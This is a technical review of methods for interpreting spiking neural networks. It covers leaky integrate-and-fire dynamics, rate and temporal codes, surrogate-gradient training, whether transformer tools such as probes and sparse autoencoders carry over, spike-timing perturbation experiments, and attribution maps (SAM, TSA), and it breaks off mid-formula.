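# Interpreting spiking neural networks: existing methods and whether tools built for transformers carry over

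## What happens inside a spiking network, and what is there to interpret?

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose neurons send one another binary spikes over a series of time steps. A conventional neuron outputs a continuous number, such as 0.73, once for each input, while a spiking neuron outputs a 1 or a 0 at every time step. Between steps, it keeps an internal voltage, called the membrane potential, which incoming spikes raise or lower and which decays when none arrive. The design comes from biology, but engineers are drawn to it mainly because it can save energy. Most neurons are silent most of the time, and silent neurons use little energy on hardware built for spiking networks. *SVEBI* (De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues) cites energy use up to 16 times lower on Intel's Loihi, a chip for spiking networks, than for AI models on conventional hardware.

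Interpreting a trained network means working out what its internal activity represents and how that activity produces the output. Researchers have many tools for doing this with conventional networks, but few for spiking neural networks (SNNs). Many of the newer tools were developed on transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. De Laet and colleagues call research on interpreting SNNs "almost non-existent" and say that existing methods do not apply directly, because an SNN passes information as spikes spread over time. How serious that obstacle is depends on what a spiking neuron does from one time step to the next.

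### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual choice in trained SNNs is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It goes back to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg, timed the twitch, and concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a resistor and a capacitor wired together. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write the neuron in discrete time as

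U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − θS[t−1]

with an output spike, S[t] = 1, whenever U[t] > θ, and S[t] = 0 otherwise.

U is the membrane potential, the neuron's voltage. The first term is the leak: at each step the neuron keeps a fraction β of its previous voltage. The second term is the input X[t] multiplied by the connection's weight W, summed over all connections if the neuron has several. The third term is the reset, which subtracts the threshold θ from the voltage one step after a spike. The leak factor β is related to a physical time constant τ by β = e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the step length. With steps of 2 milliseconds, β = 0.9 corresponds to a τ of about 19 milliseconds, within the range of 1 to 100 milliseconds that Eshraghian and colleagues give as typical.

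Suppose a neuron with β = 0.9, θ = 1 and a single input of weight 0.6 starts at U = 0 and receives input spikes at steps 1 and 2. The first spike raises U to 0.6. By step 2, U has leaked to 0.54, and the second spike raises it to 1.14. This is above the threshold, so the neuron fires.

If the second input spike arrives at step 7 instead, the 0.6 from step 1 leaks for six steps and shrinks to about 0.32. Adding 0.6 gives about 0.92, and the neuron stays silent. Both runs had two input spikes through the same connection, and only the gap between them differed. A gap of three steps still brings U to 1.04, but a gap of four brings it to only 0.99, so this neuron detects pairs of spikes no more than three steps apart.

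The gap matters because of the leak. With β set to 1, which gives the plain integrate-and-fire neuron common on low-power chips, both patterns bring U to 1.2 and cause a spike, though at different times. Order can matter too. If the leaky neuron has one input of weight 0.9 and another of weight 0.3, and they spike three steps apart, U reaches 1.12 and the neuron spikes when the weaker input comes first, but U ends at only 0.96, with no spike, when the stronger one does.

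The reset comes in two common forms. The equation above uses the soft reset, which subtracts θ and leaves any excess in place. A hard reset sets the voltage to a fixed value, usually zero. The choice can change the output. If a burst of input drives U to 1.9, the neuron fires under either rule. Under a soft reset, an input of 0.6 at the next step brings U to 1.31 and the neuron fires again. Under a hard reset, the excess is discarded, so the same input brings U only to 0.6 and the neuron does not fire. Standard software lets users choose between the two forms with one setting. snnTorch, a Python package for building SNNs, offers subtraction, reset to zero and no reset, while SpikingJelly, another library, switches from hard to soft when the user leaves the reset voltage empty. A list of weights therefore does not fully specify a spiking network, and an explanation that leaves out the reset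 rule may describe a different network.

Many models add a second hidden quantity. In *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019), it is a synaptic current. An arriving spike adds to this current instead of directly to the voltage. The current has its own decay factor α and feeds the voltage over several steps, so each neuron's state is a pair of numbers, current and voltage. The paper uses this to show that an SNN is a special case of a recurrent neural network, a network whose state at one step depends on its state at the step before. This holds even if no neuron connects back to itself or to its neighbours, since the leak alone carries the past forward.

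### Rate codes and temporal codes

In a rate code, only the number of spikes in a window carries information. In a temporal code, the times, order, intervals or synchrony of the spikes carry information too. This gives a temporal code much more capacity, since over ten time steps a neuron can produce only eleven different spike counts, from zero to ten, but 1,024 different spike patterns.

Eshraghian and colleagues describe the practical merits of rate codes and timing codes. A rate code tolerates errors, since one missing spike among many changes little, and its extra spikes also provide more signal for training. Codes that rely on a single well-timed spike are faster and use less energy. If a neuron fires ten times a second and a person reacts in a quarter of a second, the neuron has time for only two or three spikes before the reaction, too few to estimate a rate well. The distinction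 between the two kinds of code also depends on the window over which spikes are counted. A single count over a full second discards the timing within that second, while a list of counts from five-millisecond windows is itself a record of timing.

The pair-detecting neuron above shows that a LIF neuron *can* respond to timing. A trained network of such neurons may still not rely on timing to do its task, and only experiments on that network can show whether it does.

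### How data gets in and answers come out

An image has no time axis, so researchers have to add one. The simplest method is to feed the same pixel values into the first layer as a constant current at every time step, and that layer turns them into spikes. De Laet and colleagues do this for 10 time steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and 25 in a deeper one that classifies photographs of animals. With rate coding, a pixel's brightness sets the chance that its input neuron spikes at each step. With latency coding, the neuron spikes at most once, early if the pixel is bright and late or never if it is dark. Eshraghian and colleagues warn that converting ordinary data into spikes nearly always reduces accuracy, and in their experience rate coding reduces it less than latency coding.

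An event camera avoids the conversion. Each pixel independently reports only changes in brightness, with a resolution down to microseconds, so a still scene produces almost nothing and a waving hand produces a dense cloud of events. Some benchmark datasets record natural movement, such as eleven hand gestures. Others are converted from pictures. For N-MNIST, researchers displayed the MNIST handwritten digits on a screen and recorded them with a camera that made small eye-like movements. This difference matters when interpreting results on "event data", because the timing in N-MNIST comes from the camera's motion over a still digit, whereas the timing in a gesture recording is part of what the network must recognise.

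The standard way to convert sound into spikes imitates the ear, in steps described in *The Heidelberg spiking datasets for the systematic evaluation of spiking neural networks* (2019). A model of the basilar membrane, the vibrating strip in the inner ear, first separates the recording into frequencies, much as a spectrogram does. A model of the hair cells then converts each frequency band into firing rates. Finally, a layer of model bushy cells, neurons further along the auditory pathway, makes the spikes lock more tightly to the phase of the sound. The best-known dataset made this way is the Spiking Heidelberg Digits, which contains spoken digits in German and English, divided into 20 classes. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) represents each recording as one second of spikes on 700 input channels ordered by frequency, divided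 into 500 steps of 2 milliseconds. This gives 350,000 places where a spike may or may not occur, and explaining one of the network's decisions requires identifying which of them affected it.

A spiking network needs a rule for turning the activity of its last layer into an answer. A classifier normally has one output neuron, or a group of them, for each class. The predicted class may be the one whose neurons spike the most or the one whose neurons fire first. Another option is to use the membrane potential. De Laet and colleagues switch off spiking and reset in the last layer, let the membrane potential build up, and pick the class with the highest potential after the final time step.

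A spike count treats early and late output spikes equally, whereas a final voltage gives more weight to recent inputs. If the output neuron doesn't spike or reset, its final voltage is the sum of its weighted inputs, each multiplied by β once for every step since it arrived. With β = 0.9 and 25 steps, an input at the first step keeps only about 8 per cent of its weight, while an input at the last step keeps all of it. A map that shows late spikes as important in such a network may therefore reflect only the readout rule, not the image.

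The readout is also weak evidence about how earlier layers encode information. As Eshraghian and colleagues point out, the input encoding does not constrain how the output is decoded, and the hidden layers can use a different code from either. A network whose output is read as a spike count can still contain pair detectors.

### Training with surrogate gradients

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the error. For a weight into a spiking neuron, the calculation multiplies how the error depends on the output spike, how the spike depends on the voltage, and how the voltage depends on the weight. A spike is a step function of voltage, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The whole product is therefore zero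 or undefined, and gives no direction in which to move the weight.

With input spikes at steps 1 and 7, the worked neuron ended at a voltage of 0.92 and stayed silent. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.61 brings the final voltage to 0.93, but the neuron still doesn't fire and the error doesn't change. The neuron would fire only if the weight passed about 0.65. The exact derivative of the error is zero at the current weight, so it doesn't show how close the threshold is.

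A surrogate gradient is a smooth stand-in for the missing slope. The network still produces all-or-nothing spikes on the forward pass, but on the backward pass, which works out the weight changes, the training procedure replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a smooth curve centred on the threshold. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, the stand-in slope at a voltage of 0.92 is close to its maximum of 0.25, so the near miss yields a usable learning signal. To cover the whole input, the procedure "unrolls" the network into one copy per time step, all with the same weights, and passes the errors back through them. The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little, since Neftci and colleagues found successful examples with piecewise linear, sigmoidal and exponential forms. Eshraghian and colleagues write that they have "no idea why" the default surrogate in their package "works so well".

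Other training methods partly fix the network's code in advance, which affects how it can be interpreted. One is to train a conventional network and then convert it to a spiking one, usually by treating each continuous activation as a firing rate. A network converted this way has a rate code, at least approximately. Another approach, which began with SpikeProp in the early 2000s, takes derivatives of the spike times. SpikeProp in its original form requires every hidden neuron to fire exactly once, which imposes a temporal code. Surrogate gradients impose neither code. Neftci and colleagues count this as an advantage because the engineer need not specify a coding scheme for the hidden layers. However, anyone interpreting the network must then work out which scheme it uses.

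### What an experimenter can record

In a simulation, every quantity in the equations is open to inspection. The example code in the snnTorch documentation saves the output layer's spikes and voltages at each step with two added lines. The main things to record are:

- Spikes, one bit per neuron per time step. A hidden layer of 128 neurons running on the spoken digits produces 64,000 bits for one recording.
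- Membrane potentials, equally numerous but continuous.
- Synaptic currents, in models that have them.
- Weights, together with each neuron's β and θ, which the training procedure may also have learned.
- Delays, in networks whose connections hold a spike back for a set number of steps before delivering it.

Weights and delays stay fixed during a run, but they take effect at particular times. With a delay of five steps, the voltage at a given step depends on a spike from five steps earlier.

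Spikes do not completely describe a network's state, even though they are all that one neuron sends to another. Compare two copies of the worked neuron. The first receives input spikes at steps 1 and 7, the second only at step 7. Neither fires through step 10, so their output records up to then are identical strings of zeros. Both then receive a spike at step 11. The first reaches 1.20 and fires, while the second reaches 0.99 and does not. Their membrane potentials already differed before that spike, but no analysis of their output spikes up to step 10 could have found the difference.

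Averaging spikes over time loses more information. De Laet and colleagues get one activity map per filter (a small pattern detector in an image network) by taking the mean of its spikes over all time steps, and they list the possible loss of temporal information among their method's limitations. The two input patterns of the worked neuron both average 0.2 over ten steps, yet only one makes it fire. This loss may be tolerable for a network shown a still image, but it is risky for one given spoken digits.

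### Four tools from transformer research

A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as fragments of words, and each layer holds one vector, a list of continuous numbers, for each piece. Most of the tools below analyze these vectors. To use one on an SNN, the experimenter must first decide whether the vector will be a layer's spikes at one step, its voltages at that step, its spike counts over the whole run, or some combination. The definitions leave this choice open, but each tool rests on an assumption that makes some choices safer than others.

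A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen variable from a network's hidden activity. The experimenter labels a set of inputs, records the activity each one causes, and trains the probe to predict the label. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a speech recognition case in which linear probes on the last encoder layer distinguished word categories with 85.6 per cent accuracy. Probing assumes that the recorded activity vector encodes the variable in a form the probe can extract, which for a linear probe means along a direction. A probe trained on spike counts will therefore miss anything the network encodes only in spike timing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that even a successful probe finds only correlations, and the network may not use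 the variable at all.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks store more features than they have neurons, and SAEs are meant to separate those features. Given an activity vector x, the encoder computes h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and h is much longer than x. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. The method assumes that features are directions, that they combine by addition, that a stronger feature means a longer vector, and that few are active at once. Even on transformers, the reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report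 that when researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The assumption about feature strength seems ill-suited to a vector of spikes at a single step, because a spike has no strength, although voltages and spike counts do vary in size.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state in one run with the state from another run, or with zeros or an average, to see how the output changes. Cirillo and colleagues tested this on a transformer that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one early module with that module's output from a run on a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped. Unlike probing, patching tests cause and effect, but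 it assumes that the experimenter can fully replace a component's contribution to one run with its contribution to the other. This takes care in an SNN, because if a neuron's spikes are replaced at step 7, its membrane potential still carries the history of the original run and can influence step 8. Patching one neuron at one step at a time also requires many experiments. A layer of 128 neurons over 500 steps needs 64,000 for each pair of inputs.

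A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections shown to carry out a particular computation. Researchers usually find one by drawing the network as a graph whose nodes hold activity and whose connections all run forward, then removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. They then check whether the remaining circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour, and whether it includes unnecessary parts or omits necessary ones. Sharkey and colleagues caution that a circuit may match the network well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs. The method assumes that each activity vector can serve as a node, and that everything influencing it arrives along a drawn connection. A spiking network has loops in time, and unrolling removes them by making a separate copy of every neuron for each time step.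 In the unrolled graph, each neuron also connects to its own next copy, once through the leak β and once through the reset, and neither connection appears in the network's weight matrix.

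## Do trained spiking networks actually use spike timing?

If only the number of spikes matters in a trained network, an analyst can add up each neuron's spikes instead of unrolling the network over time. A run of a 128-neuron layer then becomes one vector of 128 counts, which a probe or sparse autoencoder can handle much as it would a transformer's activations. Activation patching also gets easier, because the analyst can patch in any spike train with the right count. But if the network depends on when spikes occur, the counts leave out information it uses, and the probe or autoencoder still produces a result with no sign that anything is missing.

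Some training methods settle the matter in advance. A network converted from a conventional one has roughly a rate code. At the other extreme is a design by Mostafa (2016), in *Supervised learning based on temporal coding in spiking neural networks*, in which each neuron fires at most once and its value is the time of that spike. With times measured in units of the synaptic time constant, a threshold of 1 and z = e^t, a neuron's spike time follows from

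z_out = Σ wᵢzᵢ / (Σ wᵢ − 1)

where the sums cover only the inputs that arrive before the neuron fires. A single input of weight 1.5 at time 0 makes the neuron fire at time 1.10. A second input of weight 1 at time 0.5 brings the spike forward to 0.74. The count is one in both cases, so it shows no difference.

Even this network yields an ordinary vector, with one spike time per neuron instead of one spike count. The formula is also linear in z as long as the same inputs arrive before the spike. A temporal code therefore doesn't rule out tools that work on vectors, provided the analyst knows which vector to give them. For networks trained with surrogate gradients, the analyst needs experiments to choose that vector.

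### Tasks that need intervals or synchrony

In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) ran the most direct experiments on this question. They began with two artificial tasks in which they controlled exactly what information the spikes carried.

In the interval task, ten input neurons each fire pairs of spikes during one second. The gap between paired spikes depends on the class, and the firing rate also gives partial information about the class. A network with one hidden layer of 100 spiking neurons and no recurrent connections reached about 95 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The experimenters then replaced a growing share of the spikes with the same number of spikes at random times. Replacing half the spikes leaves only about a quarter of the pairs intact. Beyond that point, accuracy settled near 75 per cent, the most that the rates alone could support, so the intervals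 added about 20 percentage points.

The synchrony task has 60 input neurons in three groups. In each short window, two of the groups are busy or quiet together while the third does the opposite, and the class depends on which two match. Each group switches at random and the totals are balanced, so spike counts over the whole run don't reveal the class. A network with only three hidden neurons classified nearly every example correctly. When the experimenters made busy and quiet windows more alike, accuracy fell towards chance (33.3 per cent).

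Both results show that surrogate-gradient training can produce a network that uses timing in its input, but not that its hidden layers use a temporal code. A neuron that fires when two groups are active together turns a coincidence into a spike, and the next layer may depend only on the number of those spikes. The pair detector described earlier does the same with intervals. So a network can be sensitive to input timing and still have a hidden layer that an analyst could safely summarise with spike counts.

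### Speech with the spike counts equalised

Real data carries information in both spike counts and spike timing. In the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD) and the Spiking Speech Commands (SSC), a larger set of spoken words in 35 classes, some channels spike much more for some words than for others. Yu and colleagues found that a conventional network given only the spike counts did well above chance on both datasets. A high score on either one is therefore not evidence that a network uses spike timing.

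To remove the counts, they made two reduced versions of each dataset. They call the original Whole. The first reduced version, Part, keeps only input channels that fire at least twice in every remaining recording. If fewer than 1 per cent of the recordings would disqualify a channel, they drop those recordings and keep the channel. They then trim all classes to the same size.

The second version, Norm, equalises the spike counts. For each channel, it finds the lowest count in any remaining recording, then randomly deletes spikes from the others until they match. If the lowest count is three, every recording keeps exactly three spikes on that channel. The counts then carry no information about the word, so a network that uses only counts can do no better than chance.

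Spiking networks with two layers of 128 neurons did better, reaching 23.32 per cent on SHD-Norm, where chance is 5 per cent, and 14.69 per cent on SSC-Norm, where chance is 2.8 per cent. Adding one learned delay per neuron took very few extra parameters and roughly doubled the accuracy, to 47.86 and 32.60 per cent. A delay lets spikes that started at different times arrive together, so a neuron can detect "first A, then B" as a coincidence.

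These scores don't measure how much timing contributes on the full recordings. Random deletion disrupts intervals and coincidences as well as counts, and the filtering discards many channels, so Norm contains less timing information than the original speech. *DelRec* (2025) calls the SHD dataset saturated and points out that it has no separate validation set, so researchers have often tuned their models on the test data. Such tuning can change which of the top models ranks first, but it is unlikely to explain accuracy at five to ten times chance.

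### Jitter, deletion and reversal

A network trained on Norm has to use timing, because no other information is available. A network trained on Whole can use other information too, so experimenters have to disturb its input to find out whether it uses timing. Yu and colleagues did this in several ways on SHD.

*Per-spike jitter* moves every spike by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve. *Per-neuron jitter* draws one random amount for each input neuron and moves all of that neuron's spikes by it. Both leave the number of spikes unchanged. Per-neuron jitter reduced performance more, even though it also preserves every interval within a neuron's spike train. With a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, networks under per-spike jitter stayed more than 10 per cent above the count-only baseline, while networks under per-neuron jitter fell to that baseline.

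This seems to be because the networks relied mainly on timing *between* neurons. When spikes move independently, the shifts partly cancel. If a neuron fires nine times, the average time of its spikes moves by only about 8 milliseconds, so it still fires at roughly the right moment relative to its neighbours. Moving the whole train by 25 milliseconds breaks all the neuron's coincidences with other neurons. It preserves the intervals between the neuron's own spikes, but those were not enough to keep accuracy above the baseline. An analyst who studies one spike train at a time would probably miss most of the information these networks use.

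*Deletion* removes each spike with a fixed probability. Heavy deletion lowered accuracy below the count-only baseline on Whole and Part, and close to chance on Norm. Deletion was the most destructive treatment, but it provides the least evidence about timing because it also damages the counts.

*Time reversal* plays the spikes backwards within the stretch of time they occupy. Every neuron keeps its spike count, and spikes that coincided still coincide, so a network that used only counts would give the same answers in both directions. Networks trained on Whole did worse than the count-only baseline, and accuracy fell most in those with delays. Accuracy recovered when the reversed spikes were scrambled, so the backwards timing had been misleading the networks. This is the best evidence in the study that networks trained on ordinary speech data come to depend on the order of spikes even when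 counts are available.

Networks trained on Norm stayed above chance on reversed input, presumably because they had learned intervals and coincidences that reversal preserves. Yu and colleagues compare the failure on Whole to the difficulty people have with reversed speech, and suggest that networks with delays may be closer to biology. The failure is weak evidence for this, since any system that depends on order would show it.

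### Still pictures and event cameras

Much of the work on SNNs concerns image classification, where the network typically sees the same picture for about four steps. A first-layer neuron under constant input fires in a pattern fixed by the strength of that input, so its spike times add only a little information beyond its spike count. For example, with β = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a soft reset, inputs of 0.4 and 0.55 each make the neuron fire once in four steps, but it fires at step 3 for 0.4 and at step 2 for 0.55.

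Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Temporal Processing*, tested how much different tasks need memory between steps. They trained some networks normally and others with the membrane potential reset to zero at the start of every step, so that each step was processed alone.

| Dataset | Input | Time steps | Accuracy with carry-over (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
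| CIFAR10 | repeated photographs | 4 | 94.86 | 93.46 |
| N-MNIST | filmed still digits | 300 | 99.49 | 99.09 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | photographs converted to events | 10 | 78.50 | 80.00 |
| DVS Gesture | filmed hand and arm gestures | 20 | 95.14 | 94.44 |
| SHD | spoken digits | 250 | 86.48 | 68.51 |
| SSC | spoken words | 250 | 67.13 | 44.97 |

Classifying the photographs and filmed digits barely depended on the membrane's memory. More surprisingly, neither did classifying the gestures, although they are defined by movement. Ma and colleagues looked at individual recordings and found that a single well-chosen frame was usually enough, even to tell clockwise from anticlockwise arm movements. So a classifier may not have to use time even when its data come from an event camera.

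The large losses on speech are harder to interpret. A neuron needs its membrane potential to carry over between steps to detect a sequence, but also just to add up spikes from different steps. Removing the carry-over prevents both, so the losses might come from the lack of either one.

*Learning Without Clocks* (2026) comes closer to separating them, though for another kind of event-processing network. It compares an internal state that keeps the order of past events with one that only adds them up. The ordered state did better by 24.5 percentage points on SHD and by 30.6 on Speech Commands. On gestures, the advantage was small and mostly helped the network answer sooner. After 200 milliseconds, the ordered state classified 170 of 198 clips correctly, against 152 for the better unordered version. After 800 milliseconds, it classified 176 correctly, against 169.

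Layers of one network can also differ in how much they need memory. In *Unleashing Temporal Capacity of Spiking Neural Networks through Spatiotemporal Separation*, Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Something-Something V2, a set of 220,847 short videos chosen so that a single frame reveals little, and removed the carry-over from one stage after another. Removing it from the first one or two of five stages, or from the last two or three, improved accuracy. Removing it everywhere reduced accuracy to 10 to 12 per cent. Dong and colleagues suggest that remembering the past takes up capacity that a neuron could use for the current frame, which is plausible, though the accuracies alone don't establish it. A stage without carry-over responds only to its current input, so an analyst can study it one step at a time, like a layer of a conventional network, even if another stage needs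 its whole history.

In *Advancing Training Efficiency of Deep Spiking Neural Networks through Rate-based Backpropagation*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed weight changes from each neuron's average firing rate instead of passing errors back through every time step. Accuracy was comparable to that of full training on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, ImageNet and CIFAR10-DVS. This is another hint that the details of spike timing, which the weight changes ignored, probably contribute little on these tasks.

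### How information spreads across time steps

Even where the order of spikes is unimportant, some steps may matter more than others. Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Temporal Information Dynamics in Spiking Neural Networks*, measured this with Fisher information, which is high when small changes to the weights would strongly change the network's prediction. For each t, they let the network see the first t steps and calculated

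I_t = (1/N) Σ ‖∇_θ log f_θ(y | x up to step t)‖²

where θ stands for the weights, f_θ(y | x) for the probability the network gives to output y, and the sum covers N training images. Early in training, a ten-step network on CIFAR10 had more Fisher information at later steps. By the end, nearly all of it was concentrated in the first few. Kim and colleagues found the same shift, at different speeds, across several image datasets, architectures and training settings.

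The later steps may still contain information, because I_t covers everything up to step t, not what step t adds. Kim and colleagues also point out that I_t shrinks as the network's error shrinks, so a value near zero may just mean that the network has already reached its final answer. In their second experiment, which is easier to interpret, they added noise to the picture during three consecutive steps and varied when those steps occurred. The timing of the noise hardly mattered in a barely trained network, but in a trained one early noise did more harm than late noise.

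The concentration isn't needed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues changed the loss function so that some networks kept high Fisher information at later steps, and accuracy on CIFAR10 stayed between 91.87 and 92.04 per cent. But under a strong adversarial attack, which makes small changes to the image to cause errors, the most concentrated network scored 74.63 per cent and the least concentrated 32.58 per cent.

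Later work on images is consistent with this. *Enhancing Generalization of Spiking Neural Networks Through Temporal Regularization* (Zhang, Xu and Tao, 2025) also found that information moves to the early steps during training. Its CIFAR10 networks scored 95.72 per cent with six steps, 95.58 with four and 95.30 with two. *FSTA-SNN* (2025) reports that the spatial patterns in a layer's firing stay much the same from step to step, especially in deep layers. For such a network, counting spikes over four steps probably loses little information. Kim and colleagues left open whether event-camera data or temporal codes would give the same result. It seems unlikely for speech, since a word isn't finished after the first few steps.

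A network may be sensitive to spike timing even if its task can be solved without it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, made trained classifiers fail on N-MNIST, DVS Gesture and CIFAR10-DVS by moving input spikes in time without changing spike counts. Ma and colleagues had found that networks could do without memory on the same datasets. An explanation of a network therefore has to describe what that network does, which may differ from what the task requires.

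### A test to run before choosing a tool

The perturbations that Yu, Sun and Goodman used are a low-compute way to check whether a trained SNN uses spike timing, as long as its input has a time axis. Only the last step below changes the weights.

1. Train a conventional classifier on the input spike counts, as a baseline.
2. Give every input spike a random new time, keeping each channel's count. If the SNN's accuracy hardly changes, counts are probably a fair summary of the input.
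3. If accuracy falls, add jitter in growing amounts, first to single spikes and then to whole channels. The amount at which accuracy starts to drop shows how precise the timing has to be, and a larger drop for whole channels points to timing between neurons.
4. Reverse the input. A drop here means that the network depends on the direction of time, not only on intervals and coincidences.
5. Equalise the counts and train a new copy of the network on the result. This shows what the architecture can learn from timing. Simply testing the old network on equalised data would prove little, because that input has far fewer spikes than it was trained on.

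A network that fails the second step may not need a tool that handles single spikes. If accuracy survives 10 milliseconds of jitter, then counts in bins of about 10 milliseconds should keep most of what matters, and a list of these counts is still a vector. Binned counts can be much more useful than total counts. On an artificial task in *Reward-Modulated Local Learning in Spiking Encoders* (2026), where the answer depends on the order of the spikes, a simple classifier given total counts scored 50.25 per cent, about chance, and one given counts per time bin scored 84.62 per cent.

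These steps test the input, while most interpretation tools read the hidden layers. The natural extension is to record a hidden layer's spikes, shuffle their times while keeping each neuron's count, and run the rest of the network on the shuffled spikes. If the network's answers stay the same, the analyst can replace that layer's activity with counts, regardless of what the input perturbations showed. Yu, Sun and Goodman changed only the input, so their results don't show which of their layers would pass this test.

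A drop in accuracy proves that timing affects the network, but part of the drop may occur because scrambled speech is unlike anything in the training data. Small jitters are therefore safer evidence than large ones. Accuracy can also stay stable while answers change, because newly wrong answers may offset newly right ones. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) found this when it moved single input events by one 5-millisecond step. It is better to count how many answers change.

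## What do explanation maps built from spike times show?

An attribution map scores each part of the input, or each place in a hidden layer, by how much it contributed to an output. For conventional networks, researchers often compute these scores from gradients, but spiking networks don't have exact gradients. Spike times are easier to get because the forward pass already produces them. Two methods, the Spike Activation Map (SAM) and Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA), build maps from spike times. Both assume that a spike matters more if it is recent and has other spikes close to it, which is true of only some spiking networks.

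### The Spike Activation Map

*Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) presents SAM, a method designed for convolutional image classifiers. Each channel in a convolutional layer is a grid of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. SAM turns the layer's spikes into one heatmap per time step.

It first scores each of a neuron's earlier spikes by age. At step t, a spike from step t′ is worth

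T(t, t′) = e^(−γ|t−t′|)

where γ sets the speed of the decay. With γ = 0.5, a spike one step back contributes 0.61 and a spike seven steps back contributes 0.03.

The sum of these values is the neuronal contribution score, N. A neuron that fired one and seven steps ago has a score of 0.64, while one that also fired twice, but six and seven steps ago, has a score of only 0.08.

The heatmap's value at each location is then

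M = Σₖ Nₖ Sₖ

where k runs over the channels and Sₖ is 1 if that channel's neuron is firing at the current step and 0 if it isn't. Suppose three channels have scores of 0.64, 0.08 and 0.61 at some location, and only the first two are firing. The location gets 0.72. The third neuron adds nothing because it is silent at this step. Taken literally, the formula also gives zero for a neuron's first spike, which has no earlier spikes to add up.

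SAM favours short intervals, an idea from neuroscience, because closely spaced spikes are more likely to push the next neuron over its threshold, as in the leaky pair detector described earlier. SAM also takes little computation. It needs a memory of spike times and a lookup table for the exponential, so it could run on chips that have no hardware for computing gradients.

### Why a bright region need not explain the class

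SAM does not use a class label or any of the weights leading out of the layer. Suppose two neurons at different locations fire at exactly the same times, but one has a strong positive connection to the output for "lion" and the other has an equally strong negative one. Both locations are equally bright on the map, even though the first neuron's spikes support the answer "lion" and the second's count against it. The same spikes would also produce the same map if the network answered "bird" instead.

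A bright region therefore shows where the layer is densely active. As De Laet and colleagues also point out, nothing guarantees that this region is relevant to the predicted class.

One of Kim and Panda's demonstrations connects the maps to the network's answer. They gave a trained network an image made of two pictures, one above the other. Early maps were bright on both objects, but by the last steps only the object matching the predicted class was bright. This suggests that late activity in that network tends to follow the object it predicts. It doesn't show that the network needed this activity, because Kim and Panda did not remove any of it to see whether the answer changed.

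### Agreement with another network's map

Kim and Panda tested SAM on VGG11, an 11-layer image network, using Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained one spiking version with surrogate gradients, using 30 time steps, and converted another from a conventional network, using 500. In the fourth layer of the surrogate-trained network, the map for a lion was bright around edges and details such as the eyes and nose. In the eighth layer, the bright area covered the whole face.

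To get a numerical score, Kim and Panda compared SAM with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based map, computed on a conventional network. The localisation error is the mismatch between the two maps at the time step where they agree best. The converted network had a larger error than the surrogate-trained network at every layer tested, and Kim and Panda concluded that surrogate-trained networks are more interpretable.

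The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. A spiking network may use different parts of an image than a conventional network does, in which case a faithful map would have a high localisation error. The score is also based only on the best time step.

A γ that makes SAM look like Grad-CAM may misrepresent how long spikes matter. Kim and Panda found the highest error at γ = 0, where old spikes count as much as new ones, and the error also rose at large values such as 1.0. But their surrogate-trained network had a leak factor of 0.99, so an input spike keeps about 93 per cent of its effect on the membrane potential after seven steps, unless the neuron resets. The converted network had a leak factor of 1, meaning no decay, so γ = 0 matches its neurons' dynamics, yet that setting gave the worst score.

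Later work suggests that the intervals may not be what makes such maps useful on images. In *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation in Spiking Neural Network Training*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) replaced SAM's formula with a plain sum of spikes over channels and time steps. They trained spiking networks to make this map resemble the class map of a conventional "teacher" network. On the CIFAR10 photographs, a network trained this way reached 96.11 per cent accuracy with a single time step, which contains no intervals, against 95.37 for the strongest rival method. The training procedure had a second new component, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the map, and better training isn't evidence of a faithful explanation. Still, the plain sum is the obvious baseline for SAM, because the exponential in SAM's formula is unnecessary if the sum predicts the network's behaviour equally well.

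### Temporal Spike Attribution

*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) extends SAM's score to include the network's weights and output. The resulting method, Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA), applies to fully connected networks that classify time series. It gives every input a positive or negative score for each class at each time step.

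TSA starts with the neuronal contribution score, but sets γ to the decay rate of the network's own membrane potentials. It also drops SAM's requirement that the neuron be firing at the current step. It then multiplies scores and weights from the input to the output:

A(t) = diag(N¹) W¹ diag(N²) W² … diag(P)

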